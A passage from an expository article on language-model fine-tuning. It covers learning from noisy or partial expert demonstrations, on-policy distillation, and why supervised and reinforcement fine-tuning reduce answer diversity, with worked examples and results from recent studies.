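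Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several pretrained language models on a reading-comprehension test. But Zhang and colleagues caution that all these results are evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions no expert could have found.

### Experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to beat the experts besides removing errors by a vote, which they call skill denoising. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about invented people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining.

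In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random fifth of the facts and had wrong beliefs about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly with greedy decoding, because on a typical question about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20 per cent, as the linearity proof predicts.

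Skill selection needs no vote. It works when people write mostly about what they know, so that the data on each topic comes mainly from those who are good at it. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and right 20 per cent of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 per cent. If they wrote equally much about everything, an exact copy would also score 60. But if 90 per cent of the material on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the copy scores

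$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. In the simulations, experts knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts each, and models trained on enough of them came close to perfect accuracy. Accuracy rose the more the experts kept to their own subjects.

Skill generalisation is harder, because no single expert knows the answer. One expert might know which town a person was born in and another which country that town is in, and the model has to combine the two. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a baseline that guesses from how often names occur together. When the model could write down the intermediate step (the town), it answered over 60 per cent correctly. Abreu and colleagues point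 out that this turns the problem back into selection, since for each step there was someone in the data who knew the answer.

A developer who hires demonstrators can achieve selection fairly easily by sending each prompt to someone who knows the subject. Making the demonstrators' errors independent is harder.

### Errors in long demonstrations

So far each answer has been a single action. A worked solution or a computer program takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil what follows. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study this with a noisy-expert model, in which the demonstrator's policy at each step is

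$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the clean expert, $\eta$ is the fraction of steps with noise, and $\nu$ is the distribution of the noisy actions. The noise might represent a typist's slips or unlucky tokens sampled from a teacher model. The learner gets demonstrations only from $\pi_\eta$ but should act like $\pi^*$.

Let $H$ be the number of steps (not entropy, as earlier). If every noisy action is an error, a demonstration contains no error with probability $(1-\eta)^H$:

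| Steps | No errors, if 0.1% of steps are noisy | If 1% are | If 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 7 in a trillion |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | practically never | practically never |

A demonstration with an error can still be useful, so these figures alone don't prove that learning is hard. Sriraman and colleagues constructed a case in which it is. Two candidate experts act identically at every step but the last. Any noisy action before then leads to a dead end, where both candidates behave the same way for the rest of the task. A demonstration therefore helps identify the real expert only if it reaches the last step without noise. In a task with 500 steps and 1 per cent noise, about one demonstration in 150 does. With 5 per cent noise, about one in 130 billion does.

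The general result concerns the number of demonstrations $n$ that a learner needs before the squared distance between its behaviour and the clean expert's, measured as in the previous section, falls to a small value $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constant factors, the formal theorems give

$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+1}\,\varepsilon} \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; \frac{(1+\eta\kappa)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,\varepsilon}$$

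The left side is what any method that learns from a fixed dataset needs in the worst case. The right side is enough in every case, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a version of behaviour cloning that accounts for the noise. The number $\kappa$ limits how much more often the noise produces an action than the candidate experts do, counting only actions they sometimes take. For deterministic experts it can be set to 1.

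The exponents differ by only one, so the exponential growth is real and not a weakness of the proof. It remains even when the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. The previous section's guarantee for clean demonstrations had no such dependence on length. The exponential growth begins at a noise level of about $1/H$, or one noisy step per demonstration. Below that level, noise multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by no more than about 3.

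### Asking about the learner's own steps

The learner in the example could do much better if it were allowed to ask the expert questions. Both candidates agree on the first 499 steps, so the learner can carry out those steps without noise and then ask what to do next. A few questions are enough to tell which candidate is correct, because even with 5 per cent noise, the expert gives its real preference 97.5 per cent of the time at the last step (half of the noisy replies happen to be right).

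On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives feedback on each token, given what the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training included such a stage. In SFT, the teacher writes the whole answer, so the student also learns from whatever the teacher wrote after a mistake.

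For their proof, Sriraman and colleagues use an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every candidate policy, much like the method of Joshi and colleagues for learning correctness rules. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner produces an answer with the weighted average of the candidate policies.
2. The noisy expert says what it would do at each step of that answer.
3. The learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate, with noise added, would have given those replies, raised to the power $1/H$.

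After $n$ rounds the learner returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the clean expert on average, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps multiplies this by 4. With a fixed dataset and 5 per cent noise, the same change multiplies the worst-case requirement by about 140 billion. The new formula has a price in precision, since halving $\varepsilon$ now takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. Each round also requires a reply at every step, which is feasible with a teacher model but hardly with a hired writer.

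**When the noise is unknown.** Step 3 requires $\eta$ and $\nu$, which nobody knows in practice. Without them, the data may not determine how the clean expert answers. The ten writers' shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from an expert who always answers A, with 40 per cent noise, or from one who answers A two times in three and B one time in three, with 10 per cent noise. More data would not distinguish between these two cases.

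Sriraman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic. If the noise fraction is at most $\alpha$ and the noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$, the expert's action has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and any other action at most $\alpha\rho$. Their second algorithm works when $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$, which is the same as $1-\alpha > \alpha\rho$, so the expert's action must be the most likely one at every step. It doesn't need a majority. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it could have a probability of 40 per cent and each other action at most 6 per cent. Under this condition, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the length of the task.

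This is nearly the same condition as for the majority vote, and it has the same drawback, because an algorithm that assumes a deterministic expert treats B as noise along with C. Here the learner explicitly assumes determinism and uses that assumption to recognise errors.

### Addition and school mathematics

Keeping a weight for every possible setting of a neural network is impossible, so in their experiments Sriraman and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, with an objective suggested by the theory. The main difference from ordinary on-policy distillation is that the student generates its answers greedily instead of sampling them at temperature 1. Both methods have a forward version, which trains on tokens sampled from the teacher, and a reverse version, which samples tokens from the student and compares the two models' probabilities for them.

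The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The teacher was a small network with nearly perfect accuracy. In the noisy condition, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of its digits with random ones until a total was wrong, then made every later digit random. Only 0.3 per cent of the demonstrations were entirely correct.

The second task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher had a billion parameters and the student 270 million. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 60 per cent of the test problems. The researchers used the same model at temperature 4 as a noisy teacher, and at that setting it produced mostly gibberish and solved none. The student initially solved 9 per cent.

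| Method | Addition, clean | Addition, noisy | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | learns fastest | fails | well below the others | 0% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation, forward | stays near chance | fails | about 40% | 0% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation, reverse | learns more slowly | fails | slightly lower | 0% |
| NAIL, forward | perfect | perfect | about 40% | see below |
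| NAIL, reverse | perfect, more slowly | perfect | slightly lower | above 9% |

For the last column, only the reverse version of NAIL succeeded according to the paper's main text, but according to its appendix, both versions rose above the student's starting level.

The results on addition match the theory closely. SFT was the best method without noise but useless with noise. Asking the teacher about the student's answers was not enough when the student sampled at temperature 1, because the student made mistakes and, in this experiment, the teacher's advice after any mistake was random. With greedy answers, the student made its first mistake later, so the advice stayed informative for longer. Sampling at a temperature slightly above zero did little harm, but higher temperatures made the results worse.

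The noise in both experiments is artificial. Few real teachers lose all their skill after one wrong digit. On GSM8K, temperature 4 changes the probabilities of the teacher's tokens but not their order, so a student with access to those probabilities gets much better information than the gibberish output suggests. Human demonstrations don't come with these probabilities.

### Why a vote works in one case and fails in the other

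Zhang and colleagues report that low-temperature decoding removes errors from demonstrations, yet Sriraman and colleagues prove that learning from noisy demonstrations can take an exponential number of them. Both results are correct and rely on the right action being more common than any wrong one, but they differ in three assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data in which the experts have answered every possible prompt, so even rare situations have enough answers to show which is most common. Sriraman and colleagues take the number of demonstrations into account, and in their worst case the situation that matters almost never occurs. The addition experiment shows the difference. As long as the running total is right, the noisy teacher's next digit is right 83 per cent of the time, and each wrong digit has a probability of only 3 per cent. A model that exactly fitted unlimited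 data of this kind would therefore add perfectly with greedy decoding. The real SFT model was trained on 3 million demonstrations, about 8,800 of them correct to the end, and it learned nothing useful.

Chess has a coverage problem too, because nearly every position after the opening is unique. The vote works only if the network pools similar positions, as defenders of SFT expect a language model to do with similar prompts.

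In the theory of the vote, each answer is one action. Chess games are longer (the model's averaged 38 moves), but people keep playing as well as they can after a blunder, so the model can still learn from the rest of the game, whereas the lower bound requires errors that make everything after them worthless.

Real worked solutions lie somewhere between these extremes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined a model's wrong solutions and found that early errors typically carried through to the end, which favours the pessimistic view. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that most of the intermediate steps in wrong solutions are correct, as judged by two other language models.

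Training on wrong solutions also works surprisingly well, as Kopiczko and colleagues found. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model solve each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, then trained separate copies of several base models on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 wrong ones. The copies trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7 per cent of their gain over the base model. They even improved on problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models learn mainly how to organise a long solution, and that a local arithmetic mistake doesn't spoil this organisation.

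Two earlier studies also found that training on wrong solutions can help. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 30.7 to 43.8 per cent after training only on a smaller model's wrong solutions. However, a larger model scored higher after training on correct solutions (53.5 per cent) than on wrong ones (50.3 per cent). *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that wrong solutions written by a model could be more useful than correct ones written by people, because they were closer to what the model being trained would have written itself.

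This evidence comes from models that could already do some mathematics, so it doesn't show that a model without that ability could learn arithmetic from wrong sums. It does show that a developer can't use the table of error-free demonstrations to tell how much errors harm training. The harm depends on how many steps are decisive and how much useful material follows a mistake. A solution with 5,000 tokens may have only a few dozen places where an error would ruin it.

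**Knowledge of the noise.** A vote requires no estimate of $\eta$ or $\nu$. Learning from a fixed dataset remains exponentially hard even when both are known, because knowing them doesn't supply the missing demonstrations. With feedback on the learner's own steps, the clean expert can be stochastic if the noise is known, but otherwise has to be assumed deterministic.

### What a noisy teacher contributes

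Some recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that on-policy distillation filters out a teacher's errors so that the student learns what the teacher knows. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), students improved with a teacher that had gone through additional training, even on problems the teacher couldn't solve. They gained nothing from a teacher trained by the same recipe as they were, even on problems that teacher always solved.

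Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how often the teacher's feedback was wrong. They looked at the tokens of the final answer, which a program can check, and counted feedback as noise if it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged a wrong one. The noise rate was 31 per cent for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 51 per cent for one with 235 billion. The largest teacher discouraged almost everything the student wrote, right or wrong, rather than giving random feedback. It presumably did so because it would have phrased the solution differently.

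Yet students trained only on answers with such noisy feedback improved as much as students trained only on the rest. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave the same fixed penalty to each of the 20 per cent of sampled tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as with a teacher. When they gave these tokens a fixed bonus instead, training collapsed and the model produced garbled text.

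Penalising unlikely tokens moves probability to likelier ones, roughly as a low temperature does during decoding. On-policy distillation may therefore help partly by removing stray errors, as voting does, with the student's own probabilities serving as the votes. The experiment tested only one small student model on competition mathematics, where each problem has a single right answer and unlikely tokens are often mistakes.

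*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) warns that a confident but wrong teacher can still push the student strongly in the wrong direction. In its method, the teacher attempts each prompt a few times and a program checks the results. If the teacher does well enough, the student learns from its feedback. Otherwise, the student learns by reinforcement learning from program-checked rewards. This method beat ordinary on-policy distillation for both sizes of student in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Some of the gain may come from the rewards, which directly indicate whether an answer is right.

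## Why do fine-tuned models give less varied answers?

Moving probability towards likelier answers also removes good answers that few people give, such as B in the example of the ten writers. Fine-tuning often has this effect even when the temperature stays the same. A base model's sixteen stories for one prompt differ a good deal, while a fine-tuned model's sixteen tend to resemble one another. The term "entropy collapse" refers to a sharp fall in the randomness of a model's outputs during training. "Mode collapse" and "diversity collapse" usually mean that the answers become alike in content.

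The loss of variety is puzzling in SFT, since the log loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators' whole mix of answers. Reinforcement learning is the more obvious possible cause, and the usual explanation depends on the direction in which one measures the distance between two distributions.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence in the log loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, compares the target $p$, here the writers' shares, with the model $\pi$ and is called the forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

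$$ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward KL averages over the answers in the target, and the reverse KL averages over the model's own answers. *TMPO* (2026) explains that the forward KL therefore grows without limit as the model's probability of giving an answer in the target approaches zero, while an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the reverse KL.

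Suppose that nearly half of all writers answer a prompt in one line, nearly half write a full page, and only 1 per cent write something in between:

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the writers | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Always short | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.70 |

If a model were too simple to copy both peaks and could only spread its answers evenly or stick to one length, the forward KL would favour the even spread. A third of the answers would then have a length that hardly any writer chose. The reverse KL would favour always answering briefly. This is why researchers call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The log loss is the forward KL plus a constant, so in theory SFT is mass-covering. But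 both KLs are zero for an exact copy, so the choice between them matters only when the model doesn't match its target.

### The target of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with, $\pi_0$:

$$J_\tau(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this objective:

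$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J_\tau(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so maximising $J_\tau$ means minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Lambert therefore describes SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL.

That is correct, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shape of $\pi^*$ matters more than the direction of the divergence. Suppose training starts from the ten writers' shares, with 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential cancels out of their ratio, and A stays twice as likely as B however weak the penalty is. If the rewards differ at all, a weak penalty magnifies the difference.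 With $\tau = 0.001$, the paper's example of a low value, a reward advantage of 0.01 for A multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes A about 44,000 times as likely as B. A policy that matched this target would hardly ever give B, so better optimisation would not make the answers more varied.

Under the same formula, every answer keeps some probability, so *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But a user will almost never see an answer that comes up once in 44,000 tries.

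Some developers leave out the penalty. The average push on an answer's score is then $\pi(y)\,(R(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the policy's average reward. For the ten writers' shares, this is +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for the wrong answer C. Both good answers gain, but A gains twice as much because the model samples it twice as often. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified case with several equally good answers and one bad one. They proved that two standard algorithms, given small enough steps and no penalty, eventually settle on a single good answer. For one of the algorithms, they also proved that with the penalty the good answers keep their original proportions, so training cannot make them more evenly spread than at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)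 also traces the pressure towards a single answer to the expected reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

### One attempt and many attempts

SFT has no such target, yet it narrows answers too. The clearest sign comes from problems with checkable answers. Researchers measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $s$, then

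$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

For one problem, anything that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k. Across several problems, one can rise while the other falls. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a test of two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. Another has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It scores 10 per cent with one attempt and 65 per cent with ten, overtaking the first model at the seventh.

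The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a base model, on 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The model had to give the answer directly, without working.

| Passes through the data | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Pass@4,000, approx. (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

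With each pass over the training data, the model became more confident in its most likely answer, but few of its highly confident answers were correct. Training on easy problems was the most harmful. Near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest problems already reduced the model's chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts.

Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Over ten passes through the training data, pass@1 kept rising while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. The 100 solutions they sampled for each test problem increasingly used the same sequence of arithmetic operations, so the model was converging on one line of reasoning as well as one answer. Success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 100 per cent.

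Coverage does not always fall. When Dang and colleagues trained a larger model for five passes on 114,000 varied questions in mathematics, science and programming, pass@k still grew, but more slowly. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, it even rose, probably because learning to finish long solutions outweighed any loss of variety.

### How SFT narrows the answers

The suspected main cause is having only one answer per prompt. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly using two datasets of solutions to school mathematics problems. In both datasets, half the solutions were in ordinary language and half were in Python code. Each problem in the first dataset had a solution in only one of these styles, while each problem in the second had solutions in both.

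With one style per problem, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@k for large $k$ rose at first and then fell sharply. With both styles per problem, pass@k for large $k$ stayed nearly stable. The experiment also tests whether a model pools similar prompts. If it pooled them fully, the one-style model would use code about half the time on any new problem. Instead, it assigned high probability to code on some problems and to words on others, although the data gave no real basis for the distinction, presumably because it had picked up accidental cues in the wording.

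Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to "forks in the road", points where several continuations are reasonable and nothing in the text so far determines which one the demonstrator took. In an artificial task, a model had to find a path through a branching graph. When the solutions ran forwards, the model had to guess the first branch, and pass@k fell with long training. When the same solutions ran backwards from the goal, it didn't have to guess, and pass@k stayed near 100 per cent. On the forward version, the trained model was about as confident when it took the wrong branch as when it took the right one.

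Small datasets make the problem worse because they miss rare answers. If one writer in 100 would take a certain approach, a set of 50 demonstrations has a 61 per cent chance of not including it. Training on the same set repeatedly then strengthens whatever it contains. Having few demonstrators has a similar effect even in a huge dataset, because a million answers by one writer all reflect that person's habits.

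Fine-tuning can also erase variety that the model had before. Mass-covering applies only to the demonstrators' answers, so it doesn't protect the other answers the base model could write. Lambert explains that the forward KL shifts probability towards the new target and away from what the model knew. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples and can preserve more of its earlier behaviour. It often causes less forgetting, even though it is mode-seeking.

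Klypa and Cherednichenko say fine-tuned models give less varied answers both because they neglect rare patterns in the new data and because they forget the old data. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They then measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers to the same prompt, where 0 means no overlap and 100 means identical text. On prompts for short stories, the scores of five of the six models rose from between 9 and 14 to between 22 and 25. On a set of short writing instructions, all six scores rose, in one case from 12.7 to 44.5. Quality scores given by another language model also rose.

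The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, where overlap fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. The model had already gone through later training stages and kept trying to reason step by step, so it was a poor example of a base model. Loss functions designed to counter either cause preserved more variety than the log loss did, which supports the explanation.

Klypa and Cherednichenko call the loss of diversity an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, disagree, and they used answers by people. Their measure is the probability that two answers to the same prompt coincide, which is 0.46 for the ten writers. Writing $C$ for this probability, they proved that

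$$|C(p)-C(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}$$

If a model's forward KL from the ten writers is 0.01, for example, the chance that two of its answers match must be between 36 and 56 per cent. A model whose answers are close enough to the population's therefore cannot be much more or less varied than the population.

They fine-tuned four chat models on answers from three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. They repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming tasks, measuring how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, each model's programs were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as people's were, and fine-tuning moved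 this ratio towards 1 whether it started above or below.

The disagreement probably comes from the data. Survey data contains many people's answers to the same question, which ordinary SFT datasets rarely include. When each prompt has only one recorded answer, a model that fits the data closely becomes nearly deterministic. Plain SFT can preserve variety, but only if the demonstrations contain it in a form the model can learn.

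### Three stages of training in Olmo 3

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning narrowed the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. The study compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6.

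To measure semantic diversity, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distances between the 16 answers. The checkpoints belong to three lines:

- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT and had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, without the reasoning.
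- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The preference stage in the first two lines was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end (%) |
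|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for the largest share of the loss in variety in both model lines that included it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports the same for open-ended questions, on which the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models already gave strikingly similar answers after SFT.

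The figure of −38 for Instruct needs care, because that model started from one with 38 per cent of the base's diversity, not from the base itself. SFT on the broader mix raised this to 62 per cent, so SFT can evidently restore variety as well as remove it. But the two datasets also differed in content and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The demonstrators were also all models, and two related models probably write more alike than a large group of people would, so the 62 per cent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for human demonstrations.

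The later stages' shares of the loss also vary. DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct, which still had more to lose. On a test of predicting a program's output, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points in Instruct and only 8 in Think. On school mathematics, however, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. Instruct and Think lost their diversity at different stages but ended at nearly the same level.

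RL-Zero's 93 per cent is compatible with the theorem that reinforcement learning collapses onto one answer, because the theorem describes training without end and these models had changed little on many of the tasks. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems, against 56 for the base model and 93 for the final Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. One RL-Zero model improved from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test, and its answers as a whole remained as varied as the base model's. Still, reinforcement learning seems to preserve more variety here partly because it changed the models less.

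Changing how a trained model is used restored little of the lost diversity. On most tasks, suppressing Think's reasoning did not make its answers more varied. Its summaries did become roughly twice as diverse, according to the paper's detailed results, but their quality fell sharply. Temperature does not explain the gap either, since lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's diversity by only 11 per cent.

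### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers even if it keeps every good one. For the ten writers, two randomly chosen answers differ with probability 0.54. If training removed only the wrong answer C, this would fall to 0.44, with no change in the variety among correct answers. If training instead left A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, it would fall to 0.18. Removing C would account for 0.10 of that 0.36 fall, and the other 0.26, about 73 per cent, would come from reduced variety among correct answers.

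Karouzos and colleagues made the same comparison on six tests with checkable answers, measuring diversity once over all answers and once over the correct ones:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, for example about format (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

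Most of the variety lost in programs therefore seems to have come from incorrect ones. The HumanEval figure is weak evidence for this because it rests on few problems. A problem counts only if a model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model rarely solved any. The result also depends on how variety is measured. When the researchers compared correct MBPP programs by their structure instead of their meaning as text, the average distance between programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the final Think model.

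More varied wording can also hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Klypa and Cherednichenko also found less variety after SFT, but they found it in the wording, as measured by Self-BLEU.

### When narrowing helps and when it harms

People who ask for one answer and act on it have good reason to prefer the narrower model. The final Think model answers school mathematics questions correctly 93 per cent of the time, and it matters little if every correct solution uses the same method. Fine-tuning also improved open-ended writing. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons. But each comparison used only one story from each model, so writing the same story repeatedly would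 not lower a model's score.

Variety helps in search, because a program or a proof checker can discard wrong attempts and one success is enough. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct at the first attempt (87.7 against 81.2 per cent) but fewer within sixteen (95.7 against 98.2). A majority vote also corrects few errors when the attempts are nearly identical. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search and can only reward answers that the model tries. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model slowly when it started from the last SFT checkpoint, whose solutions had become similar. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue for protecting variety during SFT for the same reason.

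Some of this loss is avoidable. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. The resulting model kept almost all of the early checkpoint's pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint. Raising the temperature did not achieve this because it made individual attempts worse. Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage by forcing attempts to begin with different words, which suggests that training had suppressed the other approaches without erasing them. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a fine-tuning method designed for coverage raised pass@100 by 7.9 to 12.3 points above the base model, with some loss in pass@1.

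Users often want variety in creative work. Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many effectively different answers each set of 16 contained. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the final Think and Instruct models. A writer looking for ideas would soon run out of new ones, and many writers using the same model may get similar suggestions.

On contested questions, less varied answers can make one view look like the only one. Diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes disputed topics, fell by 78 per cent in the Think line. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the base model gave at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts for 28.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 19.3 per cent for the final Think model, so a user who asked again was less likely to get a correct answer. Think's answers to the PRISM questions still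 contradicted one another fairly often, but the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency. They measured how much the answers varied, not whose opinions the answers expressed, so a model could score well without ever expressing a minority's view.

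## Can a different loss preserve several good answers?

The log loss pushes a model towards certainty when each prompt has only one recorded answer, so several research groups have tried to replace it. Some soften the target so that other answers keep more of their probability. Others change how much each demonstration or token counts. In the example of the ten writers, an ideal method would keep the good answer B and drop the wrong answer C, although both are less common than A.

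### GEM: the log loss at a lower temperature

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object that the log loss makes the recorded answer likelier without regard to the alternatives. Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), adds a second term. For one token, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = -\sum_a p(a)\log\pi(a) + \sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\pi(a)$$

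Here $p$ is the target, and $\pi_T$ is the model's own distribution at a temperature $T$ between 0 and 1. The first sum is the log loss. The second sum holds down the probability of tokens that the model already favours. Training treats $\pi_T$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that this loss has the same gradient as a log loss computed at temperature $T$:

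$$L_T = -T\sum_a p(a)\log\pi_T(a)$$

$L_{\text{GEM}}$ and $L_T$ have the same derivative with respect to the score $z_a$, namely $\pi_T(a)-p(a)$. In $L_{\text{GEM}}$, each $\log\pi(b)$ is multiplied by $\pi_T(b)-p(b)$, and the derivative of $\log\pi(b)$ is $\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)$. The multipliers sum to zero, so the $\pi(a)$ terms cancel and leave $\pi_T(a)-p(a)$. In $L_T$, the derivative of $\log\pi_T(b)$ is $(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi_T(a))/T$, and the factor $T$ in the loss cancels the $1/T$. The derivative of the ordinary log loss is $\pi(a)-p(a)$, so GEM differs only in comparing the target with a sharpened version of the model's probabilities.

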